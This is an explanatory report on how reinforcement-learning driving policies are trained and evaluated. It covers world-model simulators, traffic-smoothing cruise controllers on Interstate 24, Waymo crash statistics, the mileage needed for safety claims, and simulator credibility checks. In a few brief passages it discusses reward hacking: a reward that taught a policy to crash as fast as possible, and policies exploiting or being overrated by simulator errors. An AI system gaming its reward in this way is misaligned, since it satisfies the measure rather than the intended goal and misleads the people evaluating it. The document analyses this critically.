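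Drivers also choose where to use the system. The shares of time and distance imply that cars with the reprojection-trained policy averaged about 2.4 times the speed with openpilot engaged as without it, presumably because people used it mostly on faster roads. Even a count of crashes with openpilot engaged would therefore need adjusting before comparison with manual driving. Similarly, the small difference between the two policies could reflect a preference for the world-model version or differences in the trips people took.

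### What changed in release 0.11

comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026) describe the first regular release with a driving policy trained entirely in a world model. The previous version, 0.10, used a world model to plan the correct path but still took its training images from reprojection. The new world model has 2 billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of video, or almost five years of driving. A change in how it generates images also makes them follow commanded movements more closely.

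The main benefit is better choice of speed. Reprojection could simulate only small departures from the recorded speed, so policies had little practice in speeding up or slowing down to a suitable one, and earlier releases did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on highways. comma.ai started the new policy at different speeds on an empty simulated highway and found it much better at settling on an appropriate speed. The road evidence is again about use. People testing the development version now prefer the mode in which the policy controls speed to conventional cruise control.

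During training, the developers add random errors to steering, lateral acceleration, road pitch, pedal response and delay, which they consider essential for robust driving on real roads. They also expect that a policy smaller than its simulator will not exploit the simulator's errors. This is plausible, since a small network may be unable to learn the subtle errors of a much larger one. However, the developers present it as a hypothesis in the release notes and do not test it there.

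### Cruise controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning controlled the speed of cars in a large test on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the controllers' training and the results of the test week. The aim was to save fuel by smoothing stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, one driver's braking can make the driver behind brake harder, and the slowdown travels backwards. A car that keeps a larger gap to the car ahead can absorb part of the wave.

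The researchers trained the policy with PPO in a one-lane simulator. The front car replayed speeds recorded on the same highway. One controlled car and 24 cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model followed it, and the model's settings made traffic waves grow. The researchers revised the reward several times.

| Version | Main change | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Crashes, which stopped the penalties, and very large gaps |
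| 2 | One point per step, and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | More crashes; most controllers increased fuel use |
| 3 | Fuel use of all 25 vehicles, over longer drives | No crashes; 20% more miles per gallon, but the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Small penalty for large gaps | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |
| 5, deployed | Control through the car's own cruise control | Reasonable gaps; 23% more miles per gallon |

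The first version had the same fault as the model-car reward that taught a policy to crash as fast as possible. The final reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃E − c₄G,

where a is acceleration, v is speed, v* is a target speed from a central server, E is the average fuel use of the vehicles, and G is 1 if the gap is outside its limits and 0 otherwise. The terms c₁ to c₄ are weights. The formula has no separate penalty for a crash.

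The simulated savings depended on the traffic. With 4% of vehicles controlled, the deployed version raised fuel economy in a strong wave from 37.9 miles per gallon to between 46.0 and 49.2, depending on how the server chose target speeds. At a bottleneck, fuel economy rose only from 33.6 to 34.6, and in free-flowing traffic it did not improve. In a simulation based on real congestion on Interstate 24, the gain was 9.1%.

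*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) tested a related controller that set the car's acceleration directly. On six recorded drives, again with 4% of vehicles controlled, the controller improved fuel economy by 4 to 20%. On the drive with the most stop-and-go traffic, the improvement fell from 20% to 15% when simulated drivers could change lanes and move into the gaps.

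### The safety layer on Interstate 24

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that 97 of the 100 cars ran the fifth version, while Jang and colleagues report that all 100 did. A human driver sat at the wheel of each car, and the policy controlled only the settings of the factory cruise control. It chose a maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds), and an onboard computer entered them by imitating button presses.

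The policy's inputs included whether the car's sensors had detected a vehicle ahead within about 80 m, but not the distance to it. The factory system kept the gap and reacted when another vehicle cut in. Additional software kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

The policy could usually have caused a collision with the car in front only if the cruise control and the driver had also failed. A crash-free week would therefore have been evidence mainly about the cruise control and the driver. The policy could still create some danger by slowing unexpectedly in front of other drivers. The limits on its speed setting reduced that risk but did not eliminate it.

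The reported faults during the test week were mostly in the software surrounding the policy, and a simulator that contains only the policy and the traffic cannot reveal them. Most cars were supposed to run the policy only when travelling west, but on Wednesday some misidentified the eastbound carriageway as the westbound one. The server that supplied target speeds was also offline for about ten minutes that day, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. By Friday the team had fixed these problems, and 100 cars ran the controller.

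A useful measure for such a layered system is how often the outer layers overrule the policy. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a learned policy controlling speed-limit signs on the same highway made up to 98% of decisions without the safety rules intervening.

### What the traffic data could establish

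Along 4.2 miles of the highway, 276 cameras recorded the movements of all vehicles, producing about 600,000 tracks each morning. But nobody could observe how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Comparing days was a poor substitute because traffic varied widely from day to day and the day without controlled cars had bad weather.

Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Vehicles close behind it had less variable speeds and lower estimated fuel use. On Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 10.2 within 300 m of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 m.

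Smoothing would produce this pattern, but so could other factors. Vehicles far from any controlled car may already have been in different traffic. Vehicles close behind also drove more slowly on average, and fuel use was estimated per unit of time, so their estimates could have been lower even without any saving per kilometre. The simulations measured savings in miles per gallon, so the field figures do not directly confirm the predictions.

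Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say the data suggest a smoothing effect. Vanderbilt University's project page, *CIRCLES*, says the experiment "demonstrated" that automated vehicles making up about 5% of traffic can smooth waves and reduce fuel use for everyone. The published analysis does not support such a firm conclusion. It also covers speed and fuel but not crashes, so it does not estimate whether the controllers made the highway safer.

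### Waymo's crash rates

Robotaxi fleets provide direct evidence about crashes because they drive long distances with nobody at the wheel. Waymo has published an analysis of its driverless trips in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. The distances it lists by area total 271 million miles (437 million km), almost two thirds of them in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided, according to Waymo | Implied number for Waymo | Implied number for human drivers |
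|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 185 | about 1,025 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | about 78 | about 435 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 3 | about 58 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions and differences. Waymo estimates the human figure by multiplying a benchmark crash rate by the distance its own cars drove. The comparison includes every crash regardless of fault, so a crash in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind counts against Waymo. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) specifies that the human drivers are from the same areas and period.

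The human benchmark is the hardest part to get right. Waymo (2023) explained that human crash data need adjusting because people do not report every minor collision, and that a fair comparison must account for road type, traffic, weather and time of day. Errors in these adjustments change the result, but the reported difference is large. If the human injury-crash figure were 30% too high, the correct figure would be about 788, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 77%. The advantage would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times too high. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on about three crashes.

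When Waymo published an earlier update, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles that found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Crash statistics leave out some harm, such as injuries to test drivers from hard braking without a collision.

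Another limitation is that the average human driver is a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, Waymo has used a stricter standard called NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the developing conflict. Researchers calculate whether this driver would have avoided the crash and whether Waymo's software would have. The method can examine fatal situations without waiting for them to happen to a Waymo car, but its results depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces the crash and the driver's reactions.

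### Why the crash rate does not identify the best training method

Waymo uses reinforcement learning, and its software drives tens of billions of miles in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls large-scale closed-loop simulation critical. The company says this simulation makes reinforcement learning possible and lets engineers test rare events before its cars encounter them.

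The same account describes many other parts of the system that affect safety. The cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, and use detailed maps. A separate program called the Critic looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. An independent onboard layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, and can reject a path that risks a collision. Like the part that proposes the path, this layer uses reinforcement learning.

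A fleet's crash rate reflects all of these parts, as well as vehicle maintenance and where and when the company chooses to operate. The rate can fall while the driving policy gets worse. Suppose a policy proposes 100 dangerous paths over some distance and the checking layer stops 90% of them, so the cars carry out 10. After an update, the policy proposes 200 over the same distance, but a better checking layer stops 96%, so the cars carry out only 8.

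Comparing two companies has the same problem, because their cars differ in much more than training. Even a fall in one company's crash rate after it introduces reinforcement learning would be hard to interpret if the company had also changed its sensors, maps or service area.

A more informative experiment would randomly assign the old and new policies to cars in the same fleet, with the same sensors, checking layer and routes. Engineers could then attribute a difference in crash rates to the new policy, and to its training method if nothing else about the policy had changed. They would need a lot of driving, since Waymo's figures imply about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles.

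## How much driving is needed to show that a policy is safer

A fleet experiment comparing an old policy with a new one has to run until the difference in crashes is unlikely to be due to chance. The fleet must drive farther when crashes are rarer or when engineers want to detect a smaller difference. Detecting a difference in deaths takes billions of kilometres, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each kilometre, mostly using simulators.

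### The zero-failure rule

The simplest case is a car that has driven n km without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per km, the probability of driving n km without one is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn = ln 20 ≈ 3. If the failure rate were above about 3/n, a car would drive that far without a failure less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n.

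OpenGigaflow's policy drives about 680,000 km between infractions in self-play. A real car would have to drive 3 × 680,000 km, or about 2 million km, without a failure to show that it does at least as well. A single failure raises the requirement to about 3.2 million km. A car that just meets the target has a 5% chance of driving the 2 million km without a failure, and a car that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A developer who wants an 80% chance of passing needs a car that fails about 13 times less often than the target rate.

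In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to US road deaths. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which raises the distance to 294 million miles (473 million km). The 271 million driverless miles that Waymo listed through June 2026 would fall slightly short even if none had involved a death.

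A clean record only sets an upper limit. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to measure a rate, and to show that it is lower than the human one:

| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, 95% confidence that the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
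| 80% chance of detecting a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

About 99 people would die in the fleet's crashes during the 11-billion-mile test. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known. Engineers who compare two versions of a policy have to estimate both rates from crashes, which takes more of them. Suppose both versions drive the same distance, the old one has x crashes on average, and the new one has 0.8x. The expected difference is 0.2x. The variance of a crash count is about equal to its average, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(1.8x). For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level, the difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations:

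0.2x = 2.80 × √(1.8x), so x = 2.80² × 1.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 350.

The experiment therefore needs to record roughly 350 crashes under the old version and 280 under the new to detect a 20% fall in the crash rate. Detecting a 50% fall would take only about 47 and 24 crashes, but detecting a 10% fall would take about 1,490 and 1,340.

At one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, the rate that Waymo's figures imply, detecting a 20% difference between two versions would require each to drive about 530 million miles. Large differences take far fewer miles to detect. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, detecting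 a 20% difference between two versions would still require each to drive about 275 million miles.

The same comparison is practical in a simulator. At one infraction per 680,000 km, the old version would have to drive about 240 million km, and GIGAFLOW simulated almost seven times that distance during its ten days of training. The result would be precise, but it would apply only to the simulated traffic.

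### Why each software update weakens earlier evidence

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, but a software update can change it. The 100-car fleet in Kalra and Paddock's example covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If its developer updates the policy monthly, each version drives just far enough to show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes, provided it has none. That is less than half the distance needed to show the same for injuries. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, criticises safety studies for ignoring such changes. It adds that a good record does not prove safety in new cities with different conditions.

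Earlier driving still counts for something. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock, it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had, since nobody would build such a car without abundant precautions. Suppose they are 90% sure that their car fails once per 100 million km, and see a 10% chance that it fails once per million km. After 3 million clean km, the probability of the higher rate is

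0.1 × e^(−3) ÷ (0.1 × e^(−3) + 0.9 × e^(−0.03)) ≈ 0.6%.

Suppose an update has a 5% chance of turning a good car into a bad one. The probability that the car is bad then rises from 0.6% to about 5.5%, which cancels most of the evidence, and bringing it back down takes another 2.4 million clean km. For a retrained network, even an estimate as low as 5% is hard to justify, because quality varies so much between training seeds.

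### Importance sampling

Most driving is uneventful and contributes little to an estimate of the crash rate. Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters common in the test and then corrects for their frequency:

1. A traffic model fitted to recorded driving gives each possible drive x a probability P(x).
2. The tester draws drives from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous manoeuvres are frequent.
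3. Each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) crashes.
4. The weighted total, divided by the number of tests, estimates the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000, and the policy crashes in one of every 100 such encounters. Its crash rate is then one per million drives. If the tester makes the cut-in happen on half of the drives, each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 tests there will be about 50 crashes, and 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million. In ordinary traffic, that many crashes would take about 50 million drives.

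A good q is hard to find when many cars interact over many seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to find one. The surrounding cars follow a model of natural driving, except that at selected moments the network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre. The network's reward is higher when the estimate of the crash rate has less variance. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task because nearly all the data were irrelevant to crashes, so the researchers trained only on critical moments, which in the basic highway test meant discarding 99.8% of the time steps.

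The table shows how many drives they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulation, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulation, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
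| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the rate of each type of crash agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. No such check was possible on the test tracks, where the car was real and the surrounding vehicles were virtual. A margin of 30% is also too wide to detect a 20% improvement.

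The estimate is unbiased only for traffic that behaves like the model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as modelled drivers, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate. In the model, drivers' next actions also depend only on current positions and speeds, which excludes the effect of a driver growing impatient after a minute behind a lorry. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather. The method saves little test driving when the failure does not involve other traffic, such as when a lane-keeping policy lets the car drift off the road on an empty bend.

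Testing a second driving system in the trained traffic, without retraining that traffic, was also about 1,000 times faster than testing it in ordinary traffic. This is promising for software updates, because a developer could test each new version afresh and rely less on its predecessor's record. But if the new version fails in situations that are rare under q, a modest number of tests may miss those failures, making the estimate too low.

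### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to cars. Their simulated car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements, and it receives these rewards:

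- at each step, −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the chosen movements and errors are from typical ones;
- 0 for a collision, which ends the search;
- −10,000 if time runs out without a collision, and a further −1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The large final penalty leads the algorithm to search for collisions, and the penalty at each step leads it to select the least unusual one. The test car was deliberately designed to ignore anyone who was not yet on the road. The algorithm found this flaw and produced collisions with people who moved quickly from the kerb.

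Such a search cannot provide a crash rate, because the rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths to a crash and the search returns only a few of them. Even if a policy's most likely crash is very improbable, the policy may still have millions of other ways to crash. The ranking also depends on the pedestrian model, and in this test the modeled pedestrians on average held their course whatever the car did. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, add that the method tends to find crashes no driver could avoid, and to find the same type repeatedly. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the search.

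Lee also describes a differential version, which searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. After an update, engineers could use it to look for crashes that the old policy would have avoided. One realistic example is enough to show that the update made something worse, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

### Control variates

Importance sampling and stress testing change which situations the car meets. Control variates leave the road tests as they are and use simulated copies to correct for luck in the sample. Luo and colleagues' comparison of real and reconstructed drives, described above, shows how this works. In the real events at intersections, the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 10.56 m. The simulator reproduced those events and ran many more. In the copies of the real events, the distances were larger than in the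 additional runs, so the road sample happened to contain easier situations than usual. The method therefore lowers the road estimate to 9.59 m. In symbols, the estimate is

road average − β × (simulated average for the same events − simulated average for the additional events),

where β reflects how closely real results follow simulated ones. A constant bias in the simulator cancels out, because it affects both simulated averages equally.

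If the simulator has run enough additional events to estimate its own average precisely, the formula given earlier for the remaining variance simplifies to 1 − ρ². A correlation of ρ = 0.9 then leaves 19% of the variance, so about a fifth of the road tests give the same precision, while ρ = 0.5 leaves 75%. Luo and colleagues report variance reductions of 70 to 83% in their four comparisons on real roads.

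They also tried to raise weak correlations by training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. For the four-legged robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, and 145 real tests became as informative as 200. In nuPlan, they used open-loop scores, which take less computation, to estimate closed-loop results. For displacement error near long vehicles, 303 closed-loop runs with the network gave the same precision as 715 runs without open-loop scores.

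Crash rates are much harder to estimate this way than distances. If no car crashes in the road tests, every real result is zero, so there is no correlation to base a correction on. Even with ρ = 0.9 for crashes, Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles would fall only to about 2 billion. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses control variates to help decide which scenarios to test next. For each candidate scenario, it combines a few results from the system under test with many from a substitute that takes fewer resources to run, drawing on similar scenarios. This makes the search for failures more efficient, but like stress testing it does not measure how often they occur on the road.

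### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, doubts that simulated mileage can prove safety. He told the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (Xiao, 2026), that a US company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident is technically meaningless. He argued that simulated miles have to be tied to real ones and that the developer has to state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, he said, engineers have no coverage criterion for automated driving, whereas for conventional software they have an established theory for judging whether tests have covered the possible dangerous cases. Without such a criterion, Sifakis sees no scientific basis for calling robotaxis safe.

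Sifakis estimates that driving consists of about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can verify each one separately, but they also have to verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 3,375 sequences of three, even without variations in traffic or weather. Sifakis has an interest in the question because he advises Caocao, a ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis and plans to verify them one manoeuvre at a time.

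A statistician could reply that a claim about a failure rate does not require complete coverage. If the tests are a random sample of the driving the car will do, 2 million km without a failure limit the rate to one failure per 680,000 km, even if the sample missed some dangerous situations. The missed situations can still cause crashes, but together they cannot cause many, or some would probably have appeared in the tests. For the same reason, an opinion poll can be accurate without interviewing everyone.

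The reply holds for road tests and for simulations that reproduce both the mix of situations and their outcomes, but not for scenarios that engineers picked by hand or for a simulator that leaves something out. Suppose a hazard missing from the simulator causes one crash per 10 million miles on the road. Ten billion simulated miles without a crash would seem to limit the crash rate to one per 3.3 billion miles, which is too low by a factor of more than 300, and more simulated miles would only increase the error. Sifakis is therefore right that simulated mileage means little until someone has shown how it relates to real driving.

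*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) outlines how to connect simulated results to road results. In its worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator appears to understate the risk, but the difference is only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be chance. The paper proposes using simulated results to support a safety claim only once engineers are, for example, 95% confident that the road rate is no worse than the simulated rate, and the example does not reach that level. Near misses are common enough for such a check, but checking deaths would require the mileage that simulation is supposed to save.

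### Near misses and hard braking as early indicators

Near misses could also shorten the road tests. If they are 100 times as frequent as crashes, a fleet can record 350 near misses in a hundredth of the distance it needs to record 350 crashes. This works only if policies with fewer near misses also have fewer crashes.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar link for human drivers. It compared hard braking, detected through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. The number of stretches with a hard-braking event was 18 times the number with a recorded crash. Stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes.

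The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many stretches of road even a tiny effect would be. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a narrower study of eight junctions with traffic lights, which found a stronger link. Hard braking there correlated strongly with rear-end crashes over 4.5 years, particularly braking more than 120 m before the stop line.

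These studies identify dangerous places rather than dangerous drivers. Li and colleagues collected their braking data long after most of the crashes, so the link between hard braking and crashes can only reflect lasting features of a road, such as a short merge between two busy motorways. The studies therefore do not show that, on the same road, a policy that brakes hard less often is safer.

Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes: they should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. An update to the policy can violate both. Suppose the old policy has 1,000 near misses and 10 crashes over a given distance. Over the same distance, the new one has only 800 near misses, but it has 16 crashes because it reacts later. To rule this out, engineers would have to measure the ratio of near misses to crashes again for each version,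 which requires crash data.

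## How simulators are checked and what regulators accept

Crashes on real roads are too rare to give useful counts, so engineers use proxies such as near misses and simulated driving. Because simulation is a proxy, they have to check it against real driving. A simulator can match real driving in some respects but not others, so the check has to fit the claim the developer wants to make. There is no generally accepted method for this check, and companies build and validate their simulators in different ways.

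### Three comparisons with the road

The most direct way to check a simulator is to recreate a real drive in it. Engineers record the drive, rebuild the scene, run the same driving software through it, and measure how far the simulated path is from the real one. Close agreement over many drives supports claims about particular situations, such as how much room the car leaves when passing a parked lorry.

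To choose between versions of a policy, developers need the simulator to rank them in the same order as road tests. In the Volkswagen trial, the simulator and road rankings correlated only weakly among policies that drove decently. A claim about a failure rate, such as fewer than one lane departure per 100,000 km, requires the simulated rate to match the real one.

Suppose three policies leave their lane 1, 2 and 4 times per 100,000 km on the road, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 times in the simulator. The simulator ranks the policies correctly and the correlation is 1, but it understates every rate tenfold. Even when the rates match, the failures can differ. If a policy leaves its lane ten times on wet bends in reality and ten times at faded markings in the simulator, fixing the simulated failures will not prevent the real ones.

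Checking a rate takes the most driving. After c failures on the road, the 95% interval for the true rate runs roughly from the measured rate divided by f to the measured rate multiplied by f, where

f = e^(1.96/√c).

Eight recorded failures are enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of two (f = 2). If lane departures occur once per 100,000 km, recording eight takes about 800,000 km of driving. Recording eight injury crashes takes about 12 million miles at the rate Waymo's figures imply. Published checks mostly compare drives or rankings, probably because measuring failure rates requires so much driving.

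### Xiaomi's six policies

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, which the Chinese company Xiaomi published in November 2026, compares how six versions of the company's driving policy rank in a simulator and in vehicle tests. The simulator is a world model that generates up to seven camera views as the car drives. The paper reports that the rankings matched for the two faults it gives as examples, with correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late deceleration.

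The paper does not explain the minus signs or define the two quantities it compares. If both were fault counts, versions with more faults in simulation would have had fewer on the road, which would contradict the matching rankings. More likely, one quantity rises as driving improves and the other falls, as a score in simulation and a fault rate on the road would.

Six policies are also too few to measure a correlation well. The usual method converts a correlation of size r into

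z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. For r = 0.84, z is 1.22 and the standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.09 to 2.35, and converting back gives correlations from about 0.09 to 0.98. For 0.88, the interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. The true relationship could be nearly perfect or very weak.

The matching order is stronger evidence, if the match was exact. Six policies can be arranged in 720 ways, so a random order would be right once in 720 attempts. But successive versions of a company's software tend to improve, so their release dates might predict the road ranking equally well. A harder test would include a new version that was worse than its predecessor. Xiaomi's paper does not give the number of test drives or the correlations for other faults.

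Xiaomi also used the world model to train a policy with PPO. The reward combined progress, staying on the drivable area, time to collision and comfort, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In 1,000 simulated test scenes, the trained policy had 4 collisions (0.4%), compared with 12 (1.2%) for the better of two existing policies. If the two policies had the same true collision rate, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The test used the same kind of world-model simulation as the training and measured much the same things as the reward.

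The paper reports no vehicle test of this trained policy, and the ranking of the six versions cannot replace one. Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that the simulator scores highly, even if the score is wrong. A simulator may therefore rank existing policies correctly and still overrate a policy trained in it.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes another world model used for reinforcement learning, with thinner evidence from the road. Internal road testers reported "qualitative improvements" in the resulting policy, but the paper gives no figures. The developers also use the simulator to examine known failures, by starting a simulation shortly before a recorded failure and checking whether the policy fails again. This is a sensible minimum test, because developers can't use a simulator to confirm that an update has fixed a fault if the simulator can't reproduce that fault.

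### Waabi's realism score

Waabi, a company developing self-driving lorries, compares individual drives. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, claims a score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World. Engineers rebuild a real scene with the same road users, weather and road conditions, run the same software release in it for typically tens of seconds, and compare the lorry's two paths. The score is

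(1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Urtasun, who founded Waabi, argues that comparing overall statistics is not enough. The software could brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. In simulation it might falsely detect pedestrians in crowded scenes, while on the motorway it might react to scraps of tyre. Pairing each real drive with its simulated copy reveals the difference, and also captures the combined effect of errors in the sensor data, the computing delay, the vehicle's dynamics and the behaviour of other road users.

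Waabi's account does not give the number of paired tests, the spread of their scores, or what it divides the distance by to make it "relative". If it divides by the distance travelled, a score of 99.7% allows an average difference of 1.5 m for a lorry that drives 500 m (20 seconds at 25 m/s). A difference of 1.5 m along the road is usually harmless, but 1.5 m to the side puts the lorry partly in the next lane.

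An average also hides rare failures. If 99 simulated drives matched perfectly and one was off by 30%, the score would still be 99.7%. Urtasun's five examples scored between 99.0% and 99.8%, and all were ordinary lane changes or merges. Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving. The published evidence for emergency braking or a slide on ice is much weaker than that. An outside assessor would learn more from the worst scores for each type of manoeuvre than from the average.

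### Simulations that change when rerun

A simulator may give different results when the same test is repeated. The driving software and the simulator often run as separate programs, so an image that arrives a few milliseconds late in one run can change a steering command and everything that follows. Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on the next although nothing was changed.

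In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024) found that flaky tests were common across five test set-ups in two open-source simulators. They also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. The classifiers' F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, were 82 to 96% in three set-ups.

Flaky tests can make an update seem to have changed a policy's behavior when it has not. If 50 of a developer's 1,000 test scenarios pass or fail with equal probability, the results of two runs of identical software will differ on about 25 scenarios, with about 12 apparent improvements and 12 apparent new faults. Missing a real fault matters more for safety. If a policy crashes in a scenario on one run in five, a single run misses the problem 80% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance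 of seeing at least one crash.

Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the random seed and making the simulator wait for the driving software at every step. This makes faults easier to trace but does not make the policy safer, because a real car never meets exactly the same timing twice. A policy that crashes on a fifth of attempts has the same weakness even if the run with the fixed seed doesn't crash. For a safety argument, engineers should report the share of runs that fail.

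### The UN credibility assessment

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems, which do all of the driving while switched on. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

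Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News (2026) reported in June that entry into force was about a month away.

The two texts set few numerical pass marks. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on tests with pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that authorities would judge whether each test environment, including a simulator, suits its purpose, and could also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

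The procedure for judging a simulator is called credibility assessment. UN guidelines and EU law describe it in terms of five properties, which the table applies to lane keeping.

| Property | Question for the manufacturer | In lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator represent, and what can it not? | It covers dry and wet roads but has no model of snow |
| Accuracy | How closely does it reproduce real measurements? | Simulated and real lane positions differ by less than a stated distance |
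| Correctness | Are the data, code and calculations sound? | Halving the time step does not change the car's path noticeably |
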